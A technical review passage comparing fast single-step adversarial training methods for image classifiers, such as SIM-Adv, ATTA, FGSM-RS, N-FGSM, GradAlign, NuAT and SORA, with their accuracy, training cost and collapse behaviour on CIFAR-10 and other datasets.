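
### SIM-Adv's results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison in the 2020 preprint uses a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, SIM-Adv uses the (10,20) setting, Free-Adv uses ten replays and BIM-Adv uses the (10,30) setting. The training times are for CIFAR-10.

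| Training (CIFAR-10 setting) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, BIM(4,20) | MNIST, BIM(10,40) | Fashion-MNIST, BIM(10,40) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-Adv, *m* = 8 | 73.96% | 48.96% | 38.68% | 1.56% | 7.39% | 25,924 |
| ATDA | 89.11% | 65.77% | 8.02% | 42.34% | 25.81% | 33,012 |
| SIM(2,10)-Adv | 77.21% | 54.12% | 43.69% | 92.55% | 65.93% | 26,692 |
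| BIM(4,7)-Adv | 80.83% | 56.32% | 46.77% | 93.83% | 69.71% | 111,373 |

On CIFAR-10, SIM-Adv came within about three points of BIM-Adv's accuracy under attack and took 76% less time to train. This saving is plausible because BIM(4,7)-Adv needs eight passes per update and SIM-Adv needs two. According to the abstract, SIM-Adv loses less than 3.78 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with training on BIM or Madry examples, but that number matches the gap to BIM-Adv on Fashion-MNIST. The largest gap on CIFAR-10 is 3.87 points of clean accuracy, compared with Madry(4,7)-Adv. The preprint's abstract also includes a claim that SIM-Adv outperforms iterative training, which is no longer in the 2021 abstract.

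This comparison may understate Free-Adv's performance. Liu and colleagues' reimplementation scored 38.63% under Madry(4,20), whereas Shafahi and colleagues reported 46.82% under 20-step PGD with a wider network, and Pan and Yao later measured 48.9% with a ResNet-18. Free-Adv needs only one pass per update, but the reimplementation was barely faster than SIM-Adv, so it either made more updates or did not share the backward pass.

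Liu and colleagues offer a better explanation for Free-Adv's failure on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which is that its full-sized steps restrict where the attack can go. Starting from zero, a step of ε changes a pixel value by +ε or −ε, and the next step either leaves that change in place or returns it to zero. If ε is 8 and the gradient signs are +, +, − and −, the change goes through 8, 8, 0 and −8. Free-Adv therefore never trains on a change of 4, while SIM(2,10) does. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving Free-Adv smaller steps on MNIST.

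### Was it the first?

Free-Adv resisted iterative attacks efficiently on CIFAR-10 in April 2019, before SIM-Adv, which Liu and colleagues call the first single-step method to do so. They also count Free-Adv as single-step, and their own table shows it resisting iterative attacks. They left it out of the state of the art because it had not yet passed peer review, but it had appeared at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, by the time they released their preprint in February 2020.

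Wong and colleagues had also shown in January 2020 that FGSM training with a random start can resist PGD. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, their network's accuracy was 88.77% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 89.90% for PGD-Adv. The early version of SIM-Adv, from June 2019, came before this result but after Free-Adv. SIM-Adv is more accurately described as an early single-step method that worked on all three datasets.

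The evidence for its robustness is also limited. The preprint tests only FGSM, BIM and Madry examples, which all follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. It reports no gradient-free attacks and no attacks transferred from another network, either of which could reveal gradient masking. It also predates AutoAttack, which came out shortly afterwards. The results show none of the usual signs of masking, however, since iterative attacks lowered accuracy more than FGSM on every dataset and a random start hardly changed the outcome.

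The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks were versions of LeNet, a small design from the 1990s. Each figure seems to come from a single run, although the results of single-step training can depend heavily on the random seed. No later work seems to have re-evaluated SIM-Adv, and the benchmark by Pan and Yao does not include SIM-Adv, ATDA or ATTA. The best evidence on whether SIM-Adv's central idea works comes from other methods that reuse past perturbations.

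### ATTA

SIM-Adv assumes that an adversarial example made in one epoch will still be harmful in the next, after the weights have changed, but its designers did not test this directly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* by attacking a network with examples made on its own earlier versions, from one, two and three epochs before. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the examples kept more than 93% of their strength, whether measured by errors or by loss. Examples from networks trained separately with other random seeds transferred less well.

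Attack strength also accumulated across epochs. On CIFAR-10, one attack step per epoch for ten epochs produced the same loss as a twelve-step PGD attack on the final network. On MNIST, one step per epoch for forty epochs matched 35 steps of PGD.

Zheng and colleagues' method, adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples (ATTA), saves each image's perturbation and continues from it in the next epoch with *k* further steps. On CIFAR-10, ATTA-1 is almost the same as SIM(2,10)-Adv, because its step of 0.015 is about half of its budget of 0.031 and it resets the perturbations every ten epochs. Zheng and colleagues claim to be the first to exploit transfer between epochs. Liu and colleagues had published essentially the same training scheme six months earlier, but they did not measure the transfer.

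ATTA solves a problem that Liu and colleagues do not discuss. CIFAR-10 training normally pads each image by four pixels on each side, takes a random 32-by-32 crop and sometimes mirrors it. Two crops of the same image can be misaligned by up to eight pixels, so a perturbation saved for one may not line up with the other. ATTA stores the perturbation on the padded 40-by-40 image. After each attack, it reverses the crop and mirroring and writes the new perturbation back in the right place. The table shows how much this matters for ATTA-1.

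| Random crops and mirroring | Perturbations realigned | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Yes | No | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Yes | Yes | 85.71% | 50.96% |

The two easy solutions, leaving out the random crops and ignoring the mismatch, each lower robust accuracy by more than eight points. SIM-Adv's 43.69% on CIFAR-10 is closer to the top two rows than to the last, although it came from a different network and attack. MNIST training usually has no random crops, so the problem doesn't arise there.

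ATTA-1 scored 3.9 points higher than ten-step PGD-Adv (47.07%) and trained in 134 minutes instead of 2,027. Fewer attack steps explain only part of this fifteenfold speedup, because going from eleven passes per update to two makes training at most 5.5 times as fast. The rest probably comes from ATTA's short schedule of 40 epochs, which may also have helped its robustness by limiting robust overfitting. With ten steps per epoch, ATTA reached 54.33%. Like SIM-Adv, ATTA has no published AutoAttack result in this comparison.

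### FGSM-PGI

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, started from the observation that two-step PGD-Adv did not collapse in their CIFAR-10 runs. Its first step gives the second a harmful starting point. FGSM-PGI takes that starting point from an earlier update instead, which saves a gradient computation. It has three versions:

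- FGSM-BP starts from the previous batch's perturbations, as Free-Adv does, but without replays.
- FGSM-EP starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch, as SIM-Adv and ATTA do.
- FGSM-MEP also keeps a running total of the gradient signs from all previous epochs.

FGSM-PGI also adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L(x+\delta_{\text{adv}},\,y) + \lambda\,\|f(x+\delta_{\text{adv}}) - f(x+\delta_{\text{start}})\|_2^2$$

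Here *f* is the network's output, and λ is 10. The penalty makes the network respond similarly at the start and end of the gradient step. It needs another forward pass, which raised training time from 51 to 73 minutes. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the weights from the epoch with the best accuracy under PGD-10.

| Starting point | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
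|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.07% | 46.80% |
| FGSM-BP | 43.30% | 47.47% |
| FGSM-EP | 43.39% | 47.94% |
| FGSM-MEP | 43.99% | 49.00% |

FGSM-EP without the penalty is the closest thing to an AutoAttack test of SIM-Adv's central idea. It scored 42.84% at the end of 110 epochs, whereas training from a random start had collapsed to zero. Carrying perturbations from epoch to epoch can therefore prevent a collapse and give real robustness. But with the penalty, even a random start avoided the collapse, and the saved perturbations added only 0.7 to 2.2 points.

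The momentum in FGSM-MEP is a puzzle. For each pixel value, the method updates its running total *g* and then its next starting point η:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + s_t, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\eta_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big]$$

where *s*ₜ is the sign of the current gradient. Jia and colleagues set μ to 0.3. The past total can then never exceed 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, so it contributes at most 0.43 to the new one. The current sign contributes 1 and always wins. For example, after two positive signs the total is 1.3, and a negative sign then takes it to 0.39 − 1 = −0.61. As printed, FGSM-MEP thus takes exactly the same steps as FGSM-EP. The one-point difference between them must come from chance or from details of the code that the formulas leave out.

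*Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* describes the same momentum as a way to make fuller use of an image's history. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) argues that this approach needs much more memory, may reduce clean accuracy and cannot restore training after a collapse.

Every method that saves a perturbation for each image needs extra memory. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, so one set of perturbations takes about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Pan and Yao measured a peak of 2.54 gigabytes of graphics memory for FGSM-PGI, compared with 1.39 for FGSM-Adv. For ImageNet at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, one set would take more than 700 gigabytes. Jia and colleagues therefore used only FGSM-BP on ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues did train an ImageNet network with ATTA, taking two steps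 per epoch. Its accuracy was 43.5% under 100-step PGD with a budget of 2/255, almost the same as with Free-Adv, which stores perturbations for only one batch.

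## Keeping single-step training from collapsing

Carrying perturbations over from earlier epochs can prevent a collapse, but it requires memory to store one for every training image. Other methods change the attack's starting point, the training loss, the length of the gradient step or the network's weights. Most are meant to keep the loss close enough to linear for one gradient step to find the network's errors. None works equally well on every dataset and network.

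### A random starting point

Wong and colleagues repaired FGSM-Adv by moving the point at which the attack starts. Their method, which later papers call FGSM-RS (for "random start"), handles each batch as follows:

1. Add a random change between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip the total change to ±ε.
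4. Update the weights on the resulting images.

Each update takes two forward-backward passes, as in FGSM-Adv. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues also identified why R+FGSM had been much less reliable. Doubling the size of its gradient step lowered the average robust accuracy from 34.6% to 26.5%, while replacing its fixed-size random step with a uniformly sampled one raised it to 72.9%. Both changes together gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.75 points.

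The step size α matters as much as the random start. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, while steps longer than 11/255 led to collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain this by the size of the final change. After clipping, its root mean square per pixel value is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

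For the recommended step of 1.25ε, this comes to 0.89ε, or about 7/255. For a step of 2ε it equals ε, the same as for FGSM, because a step that long moves every pixel value to the edge of the box wherever it starts. If the size of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do about as well as FGSM-RS. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step.

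Early stopping can salvage a run that would otherwise collapse. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single training batch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. With a step of 16/255, the early-stopped model had 40.38% robust accuracy but only 70.93% clean accuracy, compared with 83.81% clean accuracy for a full run with the recommended step. Early-stopped single-step training also falls further behind iterative training as the perturbation budget grows. With a budget of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy of 22.24% for FGSM-RS with early stopping and 30.65% for ten-step PGD-Adv.

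FGSM-RS reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 15 epochs and just over six minutes. PGD-Adv and Free-Adv took about three times as long with the same cyclic learning rate and half-precision arithmetic. When Wong and colleagues used these two speedups to train PGD-Adv for 40 epochs, it scored 50.69%, compared with 46.06% for FGSM-RS. Their claim that FGSM-RS is as effective as PGD-Adv therefore holds only for the older published PGD-Adv result of 45.80%. On ImageNet with a budget of 2/255, FGSM-RS matched Free-Adv at about 43% and took 12 hours, while Free-Adv took 52 hours, or 39 with half precision.

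When FGSM-RS works, the robustness it produces is real. Wong and colleagues tested two small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, which checks every permitted change to an image instead of searching for a harmful one. At a budget of 0.1, they proved 96.8% of test images safe for the network trained with FGSM-RS and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD.

FGSM-RS is less predictable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it avoided collapse on CIFAR-10 at perturbation sizes up to 9/255, but others have seen it fail at 8/255. Teymourian and colleagues trained four kinds of network at 8/255, using the recommended settings and three seeds each. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 42.5% for a PreActResNet-18 but 14.2% for the very similar ResNet-18. The ResNet-18's average and spread are consistent with two of its three runs collapsing. All three runs with a wide ResNet collapsed.

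### More noise and no clipping

In FGSM-RS, the random noise and the gradient step share one budget. Suppose the budget is 8 and the noise raises a pixel value by 12. A gradient step of 8 in the same direction brings the total change to 20, which clipping reduces to 8. Clipping the noise alone would give the same result, so the gradient step contributes nothing. Earlier methods therefore kept the noise within the budget.

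Instead, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, treat the noise as data augmentation and the noisy image as the attack's starting image. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise η from a wider range and leaves out the clipping around the clean image:

$$x' = x + \eta,\quad \eta \sim U[-k,k], \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x'))$$

The default settings are *k* = 2ε and α = ε, so a pixel value can change by as much as 3ε, or 24/255 for a budget of 8/255. The extra noise doesn't add any passes, so an update still takes two.

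De Jorge and colleagues found that removing clipping and strengthening the noise were both necessary. Clipping lowered robust accuracy, and the drop was larger with stronger noise. Without clipping, the network still collapsed when the noise was too weak, and larger perturbation budgets required stronger noise.

N-FGSM is evidence against the idea that a random start helps only by making the perturbation smaller, because its perturbations are larger. If the noise is unrelated to the signs of the gradient, the root mean square change is about 12/255, compared with 8/255 for FGSM and 7/255 for FGSM-RS. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss, and their plots show an undistorted loss surface at the end of training, but that surface could be a result of avoiding the collapse rather than the reason for it. Teymourian and colleagues credit the greater variety of perturbations.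 A shorter step and stronger noise may both work by keeping the loss from bending.

On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM did not collapse at any perturbation budget that Teymourian and colleagues tried, from 4/255 to 16/255. At 16/255, its accuracy was 29.2% under PGD-10 and 61.2% on clean images. The stronger noise lowers clean accuracy, although de Jorge and colleagues report no loss. At 8/255 on the PreActResNet-18, N-FGSM scored 79.1% on clean images and 44.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.6% and 42.5% for FGSM-RS.

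### Penalising misaligned gradients

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, acts on the loss. It adds a penalty that is zero when the gradient points the same way at the clean image and at a random point η in the box:

$$L(x+\delta_{\text{adv}}) + \lambda\,\big[1 - \cos(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta))\big]$$

The penalty targets the misalignment that accompanies a collapse, but it requires much more computation. Adjusting the weights so that two gradients agree means differentiating a quantity that already contains derivatives. De Jorge and colleagues report that training takes three times as much computation as FGSM training. Teymourian and colleagues list three forward and two backward passes, but the backward count looks too low, because an update needs two pixel gradients before the backward pass for the weights. They estimate that memory use also roughly triples.

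Teymourian and colleagues added the GradAlign penalty to FGSM-RS without changing the attack, so their results isolate the penalty's effect. At this budget, it mainly made training more reliable. On the PreActResNet-18, where FGSM-RS had not collapsed, accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.5% with or without the penalty. On the ResNet-18, the penalty raised average accuracy from 14.2% to 42.5%, and on the wide ResNet from zero to 43.6%.

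They also argue that GradAlign restricts the network too much, because it requires a steady gradient in every direction when only the attack's direction matters. Their CIFAR-10 results do not support this, since GradAlign had higher clean accuracy than N-FGSM or their own method. However, GradAlign did fail on CIFAR-100 with a wide ResNet, where its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 7.7%, with large differences between seeds.

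A cheaper penalty called ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, checks linearity without comparing gradients. It picks two random points *a* and *b* in the box and a third point *c* on the line between them, at a fraction *t* of the way from *a* to *b*:

$$E = \big|\,L(c) - (1-t)\,L(a) - t\,L(b)\,\big|^2$$

For a linear loss, *E* is zero. Computing *E* takes three forward passes and no second derivatives. Teymourian and colleagues still found that training with the penalty took about twice as long as their own method and used three times the memory. On wide ResNets, the penalty could reach about 10²⁰, which caused an overflow and ended some runs.

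### Penalising changes in the output

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) connects GradAlign to penalties on the network's output. FGSM uses the gradient to build the adversarial example, so if the gradients at a clean image and at a noisy copy agree, the two resulting adversarial examples should produce similar outputs. The paper's LogitAlign method therefore penalises the difference between those outputs, which avoids differentiating a gradient. A simpler version drops the penalty and keeps only the noise, much as N-FGSM does.

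Nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT), which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead compares the clean image with its adversarial version:

$$L(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\|f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x)\|_*$$

Here the differences for a whole batch form a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. The nuclear norm ‖·‖<sub>*</sub> is the sum of the matrix's singular values. With two images and two classes, the norm is 1.41 if the attack changes both outputs by (1, 0). It is 2 if the attack changes one output by (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1), although the individual changes are no larger. For changes of the same size, the penalty is therefore larger when they differ from image to image. Pan describes the opposite, a penalty on changes concentrated in a few directions.

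NuAT uses the same norm in its attack. Teymourian and colleagues count four forward and two backward passes per NuAT update. On CIFAR-10 with the PreActResNet-18, NuAT had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the single-step methods they tested, at 45.9%, but its clean accuracy was only 75.1%. On the wide ResNet, it scored 29.4% under PGD-10 and 7.1% under AutoAttack. Such a large gap is a sign of gradient masking, so the penalty had partly trained the network to give the attack misleading gradients.

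### Adapting the step size

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, sets the step length from the curvature of the loss, which it measures using gradients that training computes anyway. The attack computes the gradient *g* at the randomly shifted image. The weight update then runs a backward pass at the adversarial example, and extending that pass by one layer, to the pixels, gives a second gradient *g′*. The cosine between *g* and *g′*, called PertAlign, stays high while the loss is nearly linear and drops towards zero when training collapses. Unlike GradAlign's cosine, it compares gradients along the attack's own direction and is used only to monitor training.

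The step-size rule uses a related quantity. Let *p* = sign(*g*) be the direction of the step. The slope of the loss along *p* is ‖*g*‖₁ at the start of the step and *p·g′* at the end. If the loss is quadratic, the slope changes at a constant rate, and after a step of length α it is possible to calculate where it reaches zero:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - r}, \qquad r = \frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

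For the one-pixel loss 4*d*(1 − *d*), the slope is 4 at the start and −4 after a full FGSM step of 1. This gives *r* = −1 and α* = 0.5, which is the peak that the full step overshoots. If *r* is 1 or more, the slope is not falling, so the longest allowed step is best.

SORA changes this formula in three ways. It replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, α₀ = 0.02. It uses a running average of *r* over past batches, so the step length is the same for all images and slightly out of date. It also caps α* at 2ε. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the rule then shortens the step only when the average of *r* falls below about 0.68. Because the numerator is constant, α* is no longer at the peak of the quadratic, so the rule is better understood as a way to shorten the step as the loss becomes more curved.

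An update works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to ±ε and compute the pixel gradient.
2. For every pixel value, draw a step length at random between 0 and α*, and move the value by that amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip the pixel values to their valid range, but not to the budget.
4. Run the backward pass for the weights and the pixels together, update the weights, and use the new *r* to set α* for the next batch.

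At the cap, the average step is ε. The whole procedure takes two passes, like FGSM-Adv.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest step almost throughout, so its mechanism for shortening the step had little effect. Its accuracy there was close to N-FGSM's, at 79.9% on clean images and 43.8% under AutoAttack. The methods differed more clearly on PathMNIST, which has 28-by-28-pixel colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes at 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives results for a PreActResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. AAER is N-FGSM with an added penalty on attacks that lower the loss.

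| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-Adv | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

SORA had an advantage in the PathMNIST comparison. Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to choose SORA's α₀ and the speed of its running average, while the other methods kept settings that their designers had tuned on other data, mostly CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. SORA was not tuned this way for ImageNet-100, but those results come from a single run. Its lead in robust accuracy is also much smaller on ImageNet-100, where its clearest lead is in clean accuracy.

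The table also leaves out ELLE, the closest competitor to SORA on PathMNIST. With the same network, ELLE scored 34.6% under AutoAttack, which differs from SORA's score by less than SORA's own results vary between seeds. With SENet-18, ELLE scored 39.9% and SORA 34.8%. However, a wide ResNet trained with ELLE gave every image the same label.

On PathMNIST, removing SORA's adaptive step length cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random step for each pixel value left accuracy almost unchanged, at 45.4%. Teymourian and colleagues emphasise the variety of perturbations, but the curvature measurement accounted for nearly all of the benefit here.

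### Different budgets for different images

SORA sets one step length for the whole batch. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) vary the budget between images because some images contribute more to a collapse than others. They sorted each CIFAR-10 batch by the network's confidence, split it into four groups, and raised the budget of one group from 8/255 to 16/255. Training did not collapse when the highest-confidence group received the larger budget, but it tended to collapse when the lowest-confidence group did. The network already misclassified most images in the lowest-confidence group.

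In a finer experiment with 32 groups, lowering the budget of the least confident group to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. Their method sets the budget of each image from its rank *r* in a batch of 128:

$$\varepsilon_r = \tfrac{8}{255} + \tfrac{2}{255}\big[\tanh(r-8) - \tanh(120-r)\big]$$

This gives about 4/255 to the eight or so images at the low end of the ranking, 12/255 to those at the high end and 8/255 to the rest. Zhao and colleagues say the ranking starts with the most confident image, but the formula would then give the smallest budgets to the images that tolerate the largest. The formula matches the rest of their description only if the ranking starts with the least confident image.

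The method also lowers the training target for the likeliest wrong class on misclassified images and penalises output changes between the attack's start and end. After 110 epochs on CIFAR-10, the trained network had 59.7% accuracy under PGD-10, so it had not collapsed. Because the method combines several changes, this result does not show how much the varying budgets contributed.

### Resetting the weights

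Pan's repair leaves the attack alone and changes the weights directly. Because the running average of the weights can stay robust through a collapse, Pan copies it into the current weights when robustness drops. This "guard" follows a simple rule:

1. After each epoch, measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out validation images.
2. Compare it with the best value so far.
3. If it is more than eight points lower, copy the average into the current weights and continue training.

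The guard makes at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. It needs no extra passes if training already measures validation robustness to choose the final weights.

Pan chose the threshold of eight points from observed runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. Acting even one epoch late can lose most of the robustness, as Pan found by running one seed with two thresholds. The runs were identical up to epoch 18. With a threshold of eight points, the guard acted at the first bad epoch, and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With ten points, it acted one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the network finished with 7.94%.

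The guard sits on top of a single-step method with two output penalties:

$$L(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2$$

Here *z*<sub>c</sub> and *z*<sub>a</sub> are the raw scores for a clean image and its adversarial version, and *Z*<sub>c</sub> and *Z*<sub>a</sub> collect them for a batch of *B* images. The nuclear norm comes from NuAT, and the squared difference acts on each image separately. Each update needs three forward passes. A full run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7–0.8 hours for fast methods with two passes and about two hours for PGD-Adv.

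Without the guard, this method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. The other two runs averaged 50.67% under AutoAttack, and the collapsed ones scored about 7.5%. With the guard, none of four runs collapsed, and the average was 50.45%. Four runs are too few to establish a low collapse rate. As Pan acknowledges, zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%, because at that rate all four runs would avoid collapse about one time in twenty.

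The evidence for the guard is even weaker, because it triggered resets in only one of the four runs (three or four resets, since Pan's text and table disagree). The guard could not have detected one of the two unguarded collapses, because validation accuracy stayed high while robustness on the test images failed. The guarded run with the same seed survived without any resets, so its survival cannot be credited to the guard. Pan notes that even adding measurements to the code can change which seeds collapse. The guard therefore rescued only one of the four runs. The evidence for that rescue is good, because a reset at a fixed epoch, without any detection, also prevented collapse with that seed and gave 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack.

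### Why a reset cannot rescue plain FGSM-Adv

Resetting the weights to their average helps only if the average is still robust. When weights drift at random, movements in different directions largely cancel out, and the average stays near the robust region. In plain FGSM-Adv, however, something pushes the weights steadily in one direction, and the average follows a few epochs behind.

Because of the delay, a reset restores robustness for a while. But the training loss has not changed, so it pushes the restored weights the same way again, and each reset returns to a slightly worse average. Without its limits, the guard reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. With them, the network finished with 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about what FGSM-Adv reaches without the guard when training keeps the best averaged weights. Continuously pulling the weights towards the average left accuracy at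 0.00%.

Pan argues that the two output penalties remove this steady push, which would explain why the average remains usable in the guarded method. The guard therefore complements a suitable loss but does not prevent collapse in general. It also failed with a two-pass version of the method that needs less compute and had strong penalties. That version never became very robust, and all three of its runs collapsed despite the resets.

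### Settings that do not carry over

A method that needs new settings for each dataset loses some of its speed advantage, because finding them takes extra training runs. Teymourian and colleagues varied the settings of several methods on PathMNIST and tested some of the results on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10. "Default" means the settings recommended for CIFAR-10 or, for SORA, its fixed settings.

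| Method | Setting varied | PathMNIST, default | PathMNIST, best found | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, best PathMNIST setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | Penalty weight | 0.8% | 8.7% | 47.0% | – |
| N-FGSM | Noise and step size | 18.8% | 37.1% | 48.7% | 39.8% |
| ELLE | Penalty weight | 40.5% | 44.2% | 45.1% | 40.7% |
| SORA | Step-size rule | 45.6% | 46.9% | 48.7% | 45.2% |

GradAlign still failed at every penalty weight tried. Halving N-FGSM's step to 0.5ε improved it greatly, so much of its deficit against SORA came from its settings. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the search used only PGD-10, and N-FGSM's default version scored 18.8% under PGD-10 but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the same shorter step lowered N-FGSM's score by nine points.

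SORA's fixed settings worked well on both datasets, but changing them can sharply reduce accuracy. Raising α₀ from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its PathMNIST accuracy from 45.6% to 19.9%. With the larger value, the average of *r* has to fall to about 0.2 before the rule shortens the step, which is evidently too late. The same change made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, so tuning SORA on that dataset would not have revealed the problem.

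The nuclear-norm penalty's weight is especially sensitive to the dataset. Pan's method uses a weight of 4 on CIFAR-10, but the same weight gave only 11.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Reducing the weight to 1.25 on CIFAR-100, along with adjusting the other penalty, raised accuracy to 27.2%. Reducing it to 1 on Tiny-ImageNet raised accuracy to 20.5%. The guard never acted in the final runs on either dataset, so the gains came from the new weights. Teymourian and colleagues likewise had to lower NuAT's weight from 4 to 1 on datasets with many classes because training failed otherwise.

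Two-step PGD-Adv is a simple alternative when a single-step method needs tuning. It takes three passes per update, so one run takes less compute than two runs of a two-pass method. On PathMNIST, with its usual step size of 4/255, it reached 40.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, about five percentage points more than SORA.

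## Robustness and training cost compared

A single-step method computes fewer gradients per update than PGD-Adv, but this only helps if the resulting network is about as robust. Published results are hard to compare because they come from different networks, schedules and data. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to remove those differences. They reimplemented 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD-Adv in one codebase and ran each with three random seeds.

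On CIFAR-10, every method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and no outside images. Pan and Yao keep the weights that do best under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. The table gives results for some of the methods, with ± showing the standard deviation over the three seeds. LIET removes label information from the attack, and FGSM-RS-CS is a version of FGSM-RS designed to converge more smoothly.

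| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-Adv | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 | 1.39 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 1.39 |
| Free-Adv | 75.20% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 1.40 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 1.39 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 2.01 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 1.95 |
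| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 2.54 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 1.40 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 1.90 |
| PGD-Adv | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 1.30 |
| PGD-Adv, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 1.39 |

PGD-Adv with averaged weights is the most robust. NuAT comes within 0.4 points of PGD-Adv in 42% of the training time, and LIET within 0.5 points in 37%. FGSM-RS-CS is 1.9 points behind but takes about a quarter of the time. GradAlign saves little time, taking 80% as long as PGD-Adv.

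Pan and Yao describe a steep trade-off in which the methods with the highest clean accuracy have some of the lowest robust accuracy. Their results on the harder datasets show this pattern, but GAT, which uses a modified single-step attack, is an exception on CIFAR-10. It scored 85.1% on clean images and 49.2% under AutoAttack, nearly matching the clean accuracy of PGD-Adv without averaging and exceeding its robust accuracy by almost five percentage points.

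### Collapses, weight averaging and unlucky seeds

Keeping the best weights hides a collapse in FGSM-Adv training and makes the result look stable. In Pan's runs with the benchmark's settings, training collapsed with all three seeds about a fifth of the way through. The clean accuracy of 69% is the lowest of the 21 methods, probably because the selected weights missed most of the training schedule. Pan found eleven collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the training curves that the benchmark released.

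Running PGD-10 on 1,000 images after every epoch to avoid the collapsed weights adds about a tenth to the number of passes FGSM-Adv needs.

Fifteen of the 19 fast methods beat the version of PGD-Adv without weight averaging, although Free-Adv did so by only 0.01 points, and none beat the version with it. If every method used averaging, as Pan and Yao state, the averaged version is the fair baseline, and their conclusion that single-step methods can match or exceed PGD-Adv is slightly too strong for CIFAR-10.

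The choice of test attack also affects the ranking. LIET scored higher than averaged PGD-Adv under 50-step PGD (56.0% against 54.2%) but lower under AutoAttack. SSAT, a single-step method, fell 13 points, from 51.5% under 50-step PGD to 38.3% under AutoAttack, while most methods lost four to six. A drop that large suggests gradient masking.

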